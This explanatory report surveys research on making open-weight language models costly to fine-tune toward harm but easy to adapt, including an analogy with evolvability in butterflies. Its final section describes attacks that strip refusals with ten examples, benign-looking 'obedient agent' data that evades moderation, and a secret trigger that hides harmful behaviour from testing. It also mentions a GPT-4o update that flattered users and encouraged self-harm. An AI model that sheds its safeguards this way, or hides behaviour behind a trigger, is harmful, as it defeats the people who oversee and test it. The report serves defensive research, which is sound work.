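# Can a pretrained model stay easy to adapt while harmful behaviour stays costly to reach by fine-tuning?

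## The question and how the cost of fine-tuning is measured

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to turn one general model into many specialised ones, at a small fraction of what the general model cost to build. Fine-tuning on other examples can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Several research groups have therefore tried to build models that stay easy to fine-tune for legitimate work but are hard to fine-tune for harm.

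### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. In pretraining, the developer gives the weights their first useful values by running billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

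Fine-tuning starts from a model's pretrained weights and continues training on other data, such as a large collection of radiological images. The pretrained network already has most of what a new task needs, so the new dataset can be small. Some developers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds pairs of thin matrices to the network's layers. The product of each pair corrects one of the large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of 4,096 by 8 matrices holds about 65,500 in total. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, adapters can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000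 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three, which lowers the hardware cost of fine-tuning for everyone, including attackers.

Safety training is mostly fine-tuning. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, so developers train it further on examples of refusals and on people's ratings of its answers. Later fine-tuning can overwrite any changes this training made to the weights.

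An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

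### Loss, gradient, learning rate and curvature

A model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts its training examples. The loss can be pictured as height on a landscape, where each position is a setting of the model's weights. The gradient is the slope at the current position, and training uses it to move the weights downhill. The learning rate sets how large a step to take for a given slope. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. It is low in a broad valley and high in a narrow one, where a large step can land on the opposite side, higher up than before.

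One step of plain gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, the curvature is $a$ and the gradient is $aw$. Each step therefore multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$, and $w$ approaches the minimum at zero only if $\eta$ is below $2/a$. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) state the same limit for many weights, assuming the loss is bowl-shaped. A step lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so one sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all of them. If the sharpest direction has a curvature of 100 and the direction fine-tuning needs to move in has a curvature of 1, the learning rate must stay under 0.02, and each step covers less than 2 per cent of the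 remaining distance in that direction.

In real networks, whose loss surfaces are not simple bowls, the limit is less strict than the algebra suggests. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes how the weights begin to oscillate when the curvature reaches $2/\eta$, and how large oscillations then reduce the curvature so that training can continue. Most fine-tuning also uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

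### Two costs on one model

The question is whether a developer can raise the cost of harmful fine-tuning by a large factor while leaving the cost of wanted adaptation about the same. Evaluators can measure both costs by fine-tuning copies of the same model toward a harmful threshold and a wanted threshold, and recording the resources used for each. The harmful threshold could be the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and the wanted threshold could be an accuracy on a legitimate task that the model cannot yet do.

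Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) set out this aim early in *Self-Destructing Models*, hoping that an adversary would rather train a model from scratch than use the released one. They separated two kinds of cost. Data cost concerns how well the model performs after training on a fixed number of examples, which matters when harmful examples are hard to get. Compute cost is the work needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which matters when harmful examples are plentiful.

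Many evaluations of defences report results for harmful fine-tuning in detail but report little or nothing about wanted fine-tuning. The following invented numbers illustrate what these evaluations leave out.

| Model (invented numbers) | Steps to harmful threshold | Steps to wanted threshold | Harmful cost ÷ wanted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Defence A | 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
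| Defence B | 500 | 220 | 2.3 |

Defences A and B do equally well in the harmful column, but A only makes the model ten times slower to train for any purpose. A hospital that wants to adapt the model therefore has the same motive as an attacker to look for a way around the defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defence of this kind in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. It is designed to slow fine-tuning on every kind of data, and it hardly changes a model's benchmark scores.

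The ratio is not enough either. Defence B has a favourable ratio, but its 500 steps would still not stop anyone who meant harm. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a defended model must meet to be called "immunized".

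- **Resistance.** The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a highest acceptable value, $\phi$. Under strong resistance the model stays at or below $\phi$ however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance it crosses $\phi$ eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
- **Stability.** Before any fine-tuning, the immunized model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
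- **Generalization.** The resistance holds against harmful examples that the defender never had. These may be new samples of the same kind or, more demandingly, another kind altogether, as when a defender immunizes against toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers.
- **Trainability.** On a harmless dataset, the immunized model reaches about the same performance as the original in about the same number of steps.

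Strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning is probably out of reach for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards. That leaves weak resistance, so the relevant measure is the cost of undoing the safeguards.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues treated trainability as optional because a model that nobody can train still keeps attackers out. They added that without trainability, people with harmless projects would be under pressure to remove the defence. The two-cost question requires trainability, since the cost of harmless fine-tuning is one of the two costs. Measuring stability is not enough, because a model may keep all its benchmark scores and still be unable to learn anything new. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues recommend testing trainability on tasks that the model does badly before fine-tuning, because otherwise a good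 score afterwards may reflect an ability it already had.

Nguyen and colleagues come closer than most to measuring everything on one model. They defended Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. It reached 88.47 per cent accuracy at sorting news stories, against 84.10 for the undefended model, and 15.97 per cent on school mathematics problems, against 18.17. Its existing abilities slipped a little, from 76.30 to 71.74 per cent on a set of science questions and from 45.66 to 45.14 on a broad knowledge test. These are accuracies at the end of a training run, not the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, so we don't know how much longer the defended model would need to catch up in mathematics.

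### What a count of steps leaves out

The number in a claim like "resists 500 steps" depends on the attacker's choices, most obviously how many examples go into each step. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, eight at a time, which took 3,375 steps. With 64 examples per step, the same three passes would take 422.

The learning rate matters more. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained models on hazardous biology and counted the steps each model took to score 60 per cent on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One of the models had been protected with TAR, a defence that trains against simulated attacks.

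| Learning rate | Steps, model with TAR | Steps, undefended Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | more than 510 (score still 31%) | 93 |
| 0.000005 | 126 | 30 |
| 0.00001 | 66 | 20 |
| 0.00003 | 66 | 10 |

A defender who had tried only the lowest learning rate could have reported that the model resisted fine-tuning for more than 500 steps. An attacker would use a higher rate and finish in 66 steps. At each rate where both runs finished, the defended model took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended one. This ratio varies much less than the raw step count, but it is still rough because the undefended model started with a higher score on the test (48 per cent against 29).

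The number of steps also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The same team attacked a model whose biological knowledge another method had suppressed. They used a nominal learning rate of 0.00001 for every optimizer, although learning rates are not comparable across optimizers. AdamW reached the threshold in about 26 steps and Sophia in about 60, while Muon had not reached it after 765.

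The state of the model at the end also matters. In the same set of results, the count is 10 steps for both the undefended model at the highest learning rate and a model that the team had deliberately made unstable. The undefended model had reached 61 per cent on the biology test by then. The unstable model had scored 20 per cent, and its count marks the point at which it stopped working as a language model. An attacker wants a model that is harmful and still competent, so only the attack on the undefended model succeeded.

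In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) run 40 trials with different settings for every pairing of model and attack. They keep the most harmful outcome among the trials where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10 per cent. Without this limit, their search found models that looked very harmful by the usual scoring but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. The 10 per cent limit is a convention, and they found more harm when they raised it to 20 per cent.

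Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and capability at 21 points over the course of an attack and call this a "cost curve". In one run on a defended version of Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy on general questions fell from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent. A single figure for "steps to harm" would not have shown that the attack left the model nearly useless.

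### Refusals, knowledge and dispositions

Work on harmful fine-tuning often runs together three things that a defender might want to protect.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it could fulfil. An attacker has to change only whether the model answers, which takes very little fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure refusal by having another model judge the answers to a list of harmful requests.

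WMDP-bio tests for hazardous knowledge, meaning whether the model could answer correctly if it tried. A model that no longer refuses any request can still be of little use to someone planning an attack with a virus if it has no knowledge of virology. Hossain and colleagues therefore distinguish safeguards based on refusal from those based on ignorance, and concentrate on refusal.

A harmful disposition is a standing tendency to act harmfully across many situations. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment similarly, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Such a tendency can appear even when nobody asks for anything harmful. A model that deceives its users whenever deception is convenient has a harmful disposition, even if it refuses every question about explosives and knows nothing about pathogens.

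Casper and colleagues reviewed work on removing harmful material from pretraining data. They concluded that leaving out an entire scientific domain can create a durable barrier, but that filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. So if a model needs a lot of fine-tuning to relearn virology, that is no reason to expect it to need a lot to acquire a disposition. All the harm measurements described so far concern refusals or knowledge.

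### Accidents, attackers and fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning can damage safeguards by accident. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets has weakened models' refusals, and a developer who checks only the new task will not notice. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call such accidents the "safety regime" and deliberate attacks the "security regime". In the safety regime, a modest increase in the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach harmful behaviour may help a lot, because the developer stops training when the new task works. The safeguards survive if they erode more slowly than the task improves.

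A deliberate attacker fine-tunes the model until it is harmful. The defender has to commit to a defence before release, as Zloczower and colleagues stress, and the attacker then examines the released weights and chooses how long to train. Most threat models exclude attackers with the means to train a comparable model from scratch, since no change to the released weights would hinder them.

The available attacks and defences also depend on who runs the training. Some companies keep their weights private, fine-tune the model on data the customer sends, and host the result. Such a provider can inspect the data, add safety examples during training and repair the model afterwards. Attackers have evaded the provider's filters with training data that looks harmless, but they cannot choose the optimizer or remove a safeguard by hand. Attackers who download the weights can do both, and the only defences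 left are those the developer built into the weights before release.

The defence by Nguyen and colleagues gave very different results in the two settings. In a simulated fine-tuning service, a customer submitted 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. The defended Llama-2-7B then gave harmful answers to 3.72 per cent of malicious prompts, compared with 23.94 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. In the open-weight test, the attacker trained on harmful examples alone. The defended model's rate of harmful answers was 1.00 per cent after five passes over the data, 27.47 per cent after twenty and 52.50 per cent after a hundred.

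## Butterfly eyespots and the biological measures of directional evolvability

A population of plants or animals can change quickly under selection in one direction and slowly in another. For example, soybean breeders have trouble raising the protein and oil content of seeds together because the two have a negative genetic correlation (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025, in the review *Evolvability*). Evolvability is a population's capacity to evolve, and biologists can measure it separately for each direction of change. The same measures can describe a pretrained model that fine-tuning moves more easily toward some behaviours than others.

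### The G matrix and the Lande equation

Individuals differ in wing length, body size and many other traits, but pass on only some of these differences. A trait's additive genetic variance is the part of its variation that offspring reliably inherit, because it comes from genes whose effects add up. Traits can also share genes. If the same genes lengthen both wings and legs, wing length and leg length have a positive genetic covariance and tend to change together.

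The G matrix is a table of these quantities for a set of traits, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. It has three distinct entries for two traits and 210 for twenty. Biologists usually estimate them by breeding families and comparing relatives.

Selection enters as a gradient, $b$, with one number per trait. Each number is the rise in relative fitness (roughly, an individual's number of offspring compared with the average) for a one-unit rise in that trait, when the other traits stay the same. The Lande equation, which Russell Lande published in 1979, gives the change in the population's average traits over one generation:

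$$\Delta \bar{z} = G b$$

For two traits this is

$$\Delta \bar{z}_1 = G_{11} b_1 + G_{12} b_2, \qquad \Delta \bar{z}_2 = G_{12} b_1 + G_{22} b_2.$$

If selection acts on trait one alone, $b_2$ is zero, but trait two still changes by $G_{12} b_1$ because some genes affect both traits.

### Evolvability and conditional evolvability

*Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* (Hansen and Houle, 2008) uses this equation to define measures for any direction of selection. The formulas are simplest when $b$ has length one.

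- **Evolvability**, $e = b^\top G b$, is the part of the response that lies along the direction of selection. It ignores whatever happens in other directions.
- **Conditional evolvability**, $c = 1/(b^\top G^{-1} b)$, is the response along that direction when the population may not change in any other. Stabilising selection, which penalises departures from a trait's best value, can hold the other traits in place.
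- **Autonomy**, $a = c/e$, is the share of the evolvability that remains under this restriction. It runs from 0 to 1.

Take two traits with equal variances and a strong positive covariance:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Selection for more of both traits has $b = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the response is 1.9 times $b$, so $e$ is 1.9. Selection for more of trait one and less of trait two has $b = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $e$ is 0.1. The population evolves 19 times as fast in the first direction as in the second under selection of the same strength.

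If selection acts on trait one alone, with $b = (1, 0)$, trait one rises by 1 per generation and trait two rises by 0.9 with it. To hold trait two constant, stabilising selection must act on it with a gradient of $-0.9$. Through the covariance, this also reduces trait one's response by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, leaving 0.19 per generation.

| Direction of selection | $e$ | $c$ | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
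| Both traits up | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Trait one up, trait two down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trait one up | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Covariance between the traits lowers the average of $c$ over all directions from 1 to about 0.44 here, because for two traits that average is the geometric mean of the highest and lowest evolvabilities. The average of $e$ is 1 with or without covariance.

Hansen and Houle applied the measures to the wings of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, using a G matrix with 20 dimensions of wing shape, to see how readily selection could change this fly's wings into those of seven related species. Evolvability toward each of the seven was well above the average for a random direction, which suggests some link between variation within a species and differences between species. But autonomy was between 0.08 and 0.44, so holding the rest of the wing's shape fixed would remove more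 than half of the response in every case and more than nine tenths in one.

### When the constraint takes hold

Conditional evolvability describes an equilibrium that takes many generations to reach. In the example above, suppose trait two starts at its best value and stabilising selection pulls it back with a gradient of 0.1 for each unit of departure. In the first generation trait two is still at its best value, so there is no pull on it and trait one responds at the full rate of 1. As trait two rises, the pull on it grows and slows trait one. Trait one is rising by 0.47 per generation after 10 generations and by 0.22 after 30, and the rate then settles at 0.19.

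If the pull is ten times weaker, trait one is still rising by 0.79 per generation after 30 generations, but its rate eventually settles at the same 0.19, because trait two moves far enough for the weaker pull to stop it. Bolstad, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms*, state the general rule that conditional evolvability depends on whether stabilising selection exists, not on how strong it is.

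*Predicting evolutionary potential* (Hansen, Solvin and Pavlicev, 2019) tested the measures in computer simulations of individuals in a population. Conditional evolvability predicted the rate of evolution once the balance was reached, which happened sooner when changes in the constrained traits reduced fitness more. Overall, responses fell between conditional evolvability $c$ and evolvability $e$, so the two measures give a range for the response to selection. This holds only on time scales over which the G matrix stays roughly constant.

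### Selection experiments on eyespots

*Bicyclus anynana* is an African butterfly with a row of eyespots along the edges of its wings. Each eyespot has a white centre, a black ring and an outer gold ring. When breeders select for a change in one eyespot, the others change too. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compares two experiments that selected for opposite changes in a pair of eyespots. One selected on size and the other on colour, meaning the width of the black disc relative to the whole eyespot.

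Both populations came from the same laboratory stock, and before selection began, the correlations between the paired eyespots were similar for size and colour. The genetic correlation was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1. The correlation in the visible traits, which also reflects the environment, was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour.

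The researchers measured 2,254 females for the size experiment and 1,056 for the colour experiment. From these they founded two replicate lines for each of four goals: increase the trait in both eyespots, decrease it in both, or increase it in either one while decreasing it in the other. They kept unselected lines as controls. In each of 10 generations, they typically measured about 200 females per line, kept the 35 to 40 most extreme, and mated them with randomly chosen males.

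When selection pushed both eyespots the same way, colour moved 2 to 3 standard deviations away from the controls and size moved 4 to 6, well outside the range of the starting population. When selection pushed them in opposite directions, the size lines soon produced butterflies with one large and one small eyespot, in combinations that the starting population had lacked, but the colour lines produced no new combinations.

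Allen and colleagues also calculated a rate of response for each eyespot in each line, which is the change in the line's average divided by the total selection applied. Selection here means how far the chosen parents differed from their generation's average.

| Character | Rate, both eyespots selected the same way | Rate, eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
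| Colour | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Three of the eight rates for colour in opposite directions were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The correlations do predict some difference between the characters. If the two eyespots in a pair have equal variances, the rate for opposite directions divided by the rate for the same direction should be

$$\frac{(1 - r_G)(1 + r_P)}{(1 + r_G)(1 - r_P)},$$

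where $r_G$ is the genetic correlation and $r_P$ the correlation in the visible traits. That comes to 0.84 for size and 0.47 for colour. The averages of the measured rates give 0.96 and 0.17. Size therefore did about as well as its G matrix implied, and colour did much worse. The genetic correlation for colour had a standard error of 0.15, though, and a true value of about 0.87 would be enough to explain the result. The experiment can't rule out that the G matrix was right in principle and only poorly estimated.

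Allen and colleagues favour a developmental explanation. In the pupa, a group of cells at the centre of each future eyespot sends out a chemical signal, and its strength largely determines the eyespot's size. Each centre appears to be under separate genetic control, so one can become stronger without the others. Colour depends on how the surrounding cells respond to the signal, with high concentrations making them black and lower ones gold. The concentration thresholds for these colours seem to be the same across a large part of the wing, so a mutation that shifts them changes the colour of several eyespots at once.

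They supported this by pricking the wings of pupae where there is normally no eyespot, which makes one grow there. The new eyespots were blacker in the lines selected for black and more golden in the lines selected for gold, so selection on two eyespots had changed how tissue elsewhere on the wing responded. Other causes remain possible, including that past natural selection acted differently on size and colour, or that rare gene variants happened to be present for size and absent for colour.

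Twelve years later, Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues looked for the same constraint in nature (*A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, 2020). They measured the forewing eyespots of 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies in the wider group that includes *Bicyclus*. In most of the group, the colours of the front and rear eyespots matched closely. But in *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar, most species had a much wider yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one.

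To find out how *Heteropsis* had escaped the constraint, the team moved the signalling cells of the rear eyespot to other parts of the wing in 473 pupae of one species. In front positions, the transplanted cells produced eyespots with a narrow yellow ring. Where the signal crossed a particular vein toward the rear, the ring became wide, because the tissue on the two sides of the vein now responded differently to the same signal. The constraint therefore disappeared in one lineage after a change in development, although ten generations of selection could not break it and it persisted in most of a large group of butterflies.

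### Can selection shape evolvability?

A developer who wants a model to have directional evolvability has to create it. Biologists have asked whether natural selection can create something similar in populations, by making them more evolvable in the directions that past environments favoured.

Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2007), in *The Mutation Matrix and the Evolution of Evolvability*, simulated populations with two visible traits, each affected by the same 50 genes. A third, hidden trait set the mutational correlation, the degree to which a new mutation that raises one visible trait also raises the other. The hidden trait had no direct effect on survival. Selection favoured matching values of the two visible traits, as it might for upper and lower teeth that have to meet. Each population evolved for 10,000 generations to settle down, then for another 10,000 while the researchers recorded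 the results.

The mutational correlation tended to evolve toward the pattern that selection favoured, but only weakly. Under strong selection for matching, with a selection correlation of 0.9, the mutational correlation averaged 0.40 over 50 runs. Individual populations ended up anywhere from near $-0.9$ to near 0.9, because random drift often overwhelmed the small advantage of the favoured pattern.

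The G matrix lined up with selection more reliably, since selection also removes mismatched individuals directly. In the same conditions, the genetic correlation between the traits averaged 0.59, and it still averaged 0.50 when the researchers fixed the mutational correlation at zero. Most of the alignment therefore came from selection sorting existing variation, and little came from a change in the kinds of variation that mutation produced. A single neural network has no population of variants to sort, so the weaker effect, the change in what mutation produces, is more relevant to a model developer. Jones and colleagues tested only selection toward a fixed optimum and left steady selection in one direction for later work.

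Changing the goal during evolution can have a much larger effect. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved simulations of small logic circuits that had to compute a given function of their inputs and of RNA molecules that had to fold into a given shape. Some populations had the same goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations to a new combination of the same kinds of parts. For example, one circuit goal was to output true if $x$ and $y$ differ or $w$ and $z$ differ. The next might be to output true if $x$ and $y$ are equal or $w$ and $z$ differ.

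After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often switch to a familiar goal in one generation with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. The changing goals had left the genomes with a few positions where one mutation could switch a whole part of the circuit or molecule from one useful state to another.

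Parter and colleagues then set goals that neither kind of population had met, and let the two compete.

- When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 75 per cent of the circuit runs and 68 per cent of the RNA runs.
- When one part of the goal was entirely new, they took over in about 70 per cent of the circuit runs. The RNA populations showed no significant difference.
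- When the goal was a random function with no such structure, each side won about equally often.

This evolvability is directional, and it came from the history of selection alone. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) develops the parallel with machine learning, where a system trained on varied examples may do well on new ones of the same kind. Parter and colleagues made related goals easier to reach, but they did not make unrelated goals much harder. A similar method for pretrained models would improve the ratio of harmful to wanted fine-tuning steps by reducing the wanted steps, but an attacker would need about as many steps as before.

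The evolvable circuits usually contained more gates than their current task required. They also lost much of their capacity for useful variation within a few tens of generations when the researchers held the goal constant and added a slight preference for smaller circuits. There is less evidence from living organisms than from simulations. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that evolvability evolves as an adaptation.

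### From populations to weights

Fine-tuning has a close mathematical counterpart to the Lande equation. Suppose that an evaluator scores a model on several behaviours, such as its willingness to fulfil harmful requests and its accuracy on general questions, and that each score varies smoothly with the weights. Let $J$ be a table of how much each score changes when each weight changes. If the training objective rewards the scores in proportion to $b$, one small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta J^\top b$. The scores then change by approximately

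$$\Delta z \approx \eta \, J J^\top b.$$

The matrix $\eta J J^\top$ corresponds to G in the Lande equation. Its diagonal entries are large for behaviours that small weight changes can shift, and its off-diagonal entries are large for pairs of behaviours that the same weights affect.

| Evolution | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Average traits of a population | Scores of a model on several behaviours |
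| One generation | One training step |
| Selection gradient | What the training data rewards |
| G matrix | $\eta J J^\top$ |
| Stabilising selection on other traits | The need to keep the model capable |

The definitions of $e$ and $c$ carry over unchanged. An attacker usually needs a model that is both harmful and competent, which resembles selection on one trait with another held constant. Conditional evolvability, $c$, is therefore a closer measure than $e$ of how easily an attacker can succeed, and of how easily a hospital can teach its model a new task while keeping its old abilities and safeguards. A developer wants $c$ to be low toward harm and high toward wanted tasks. Some defences try to lower $c$ toward harm by making a model lose general ability as it becomes harmful.

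The comparison fits attackers only loosely. They can accept some loss of ability, and a short training run may end before the constraint slows it, as in the generations when trait one was still rising at nearly its full rate. Their position is therefore somewhere between $c$ and $e$. Stabilising selection also penalises change in both directions, whereas no attacker minds if a model becomes more capable. In the formula for $c$, covariances of 0.9 and $-0.9$ are equally restrictive, but only the negative one helps a defender, because it makes ability fall as harmfulness rises.

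A more serious difference is that a breeder cannot change how butterflies inherit their genes, whereas an attacker with the weights can choose the optimizer. An optimizer that rescales the step for each weight puts another matrix, $P$, into the equation, so that the scores change by about $\eta J P J^\top b$. The same model therefore has a different counterpart to G for each optimizer, and a direction in which the scores seem hard to move under one optimizer may be easy under another. This fits the attack runs by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, in which the number of steps to the harmful threshold varied widely with the optimizer.

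The matrix also changes during training. $J$ describes the model at its current weights, so its predictions become less reliable as the weights change. Pélabon and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, directional epistasis, in which the genetic changes that shift a trait also systematically strengthen or weaken the effects of further changes. A recent meta-analysis found that this is common and often strong, so evolvability can rise or fall as a trait evolves. Similarly, a low $c$ in a newly released model does not guarantee that $c$ will still be low after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

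Low evolvability also delays change more often than it prevents it. Bolstad and colleagues calculate that a trait with typical evolvability, whose average rises by 0.1 per cent per generation under selection of unit strength, would double in 770 generations under selection of typical strength, which is very fast on the time scale of species. Yet they found that less evolvable traits had diverged less across 24 populations of a tropical vine, which they called puzzling because the evolvabilities seemed too high to constrain divergence. The eyespot experiment lasted 10 generations, whereas an attacker can run thousands of fine-tuning steps, so even the 19-fold difference between the easiest and hardest directions in the worked example would be a small obstacle.

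*Heteropsis* suggests another way for a constraint to fail. Its eyespots became independent because a change in how the wing tissue responded removed the correlation between them, not through slow progress against it. Natural selection depended on a suitable mutation arising, whereas attackers can study a model's weights and deliberately search for such a change.

Most published estimates of conditional evolvability are probably too high, according to Pélabon and colleagues, because biologists measure only a few of the traits that stabilising selection might be holding in place. Model evaluators can make the opposite error. If they require a model to keep abilities that an attacker doesn't need, their estimate of $c$ will be too low and the defence will look stronger than it is.

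A trait can also look highly evolvable or barely evolvable depending on how its genetic variance is scaled. In *Heritability is not Evolvability*, Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011) collected 1,465 estimates of genetic variance from 157 studies and compared two common scales. One divides a trait's additive genetic variance by its total variance, which gives its heritability. The other divides by the square of the trait's average, which gives its expected proportional response to selection of a standard strength. The two measures were almost unrelated, with one explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in the other.

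Scores for harmfulness and for accuracy on a medical task also have no common unit, so comparing the two evolvabilities directly would mean little. An evaluator can instead compare each score with the same score on an undefended copy of the model. The units cancel in each ratio, so the evaluator could report, for example, that a defence cuts $c$ toward harm to a tenth of its former value and leaves $c$ toward the medical task unchanged. The eyespots are also a reason to obtain both figures from actual fine-tuning runs, because size and colour had similar correlations beforehand and the difference in their responses appeared only under selection in opposite directions.

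## Small fine-tuning runs that remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples could remove most of a commercial model's refusals for less than 20 US cents. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for why so little training is enough. These explanations matter to developers because they imply different ways to make refusals harder to remove, and some leave little hope of doing so against a determined attacker.

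### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models that had been through extensive safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune by uploading data, and Llama-2-7b-Chat was the chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

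| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

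The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Each identity-changing figure is the highest from several runs of different lengths.

After five gradient steps on ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with 50 per cent of 330 harmful test requests. None of these requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

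The identity-changing examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to describe itself as a completely obedient agent and to carry out innocent requests in that role. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, although GPT-4 had flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples. A fine-tuning service that screens its customers' data could therefore catch the openly harmful examples and still miss the identity-changing ones.

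Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers that people use to make models more useful. One pass over either dataset weakened both models' refusals, though much less than the attacks did. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes over the data did not always.

Adding safety examples to the training data helped but did not restore the original refusal rates. Mixing 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. In fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples reduced it from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still above the initial 5.5. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behaviour. The researchers produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that scored 4.2 per cent on the ordinary test but 63.3 per cent when the requests included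 a secret trigger.

Models tested in 2026 are still vulnerable. All 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested reached harmfulness scores above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also still make models much more likely to give harmful answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

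These runs used more forceful training settings than the 2023 runs on ordinary data, and they damaged the Llama model's general ability. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, a loss of a fifth, which would exceed the 10 per cent limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack. The Qwen model lost only 6 per cent of its score, so it did lose its refusals before it lost much general ability. When Guo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers was 2.4 per cent after 100 examples but reached 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

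### The first few words of an answer

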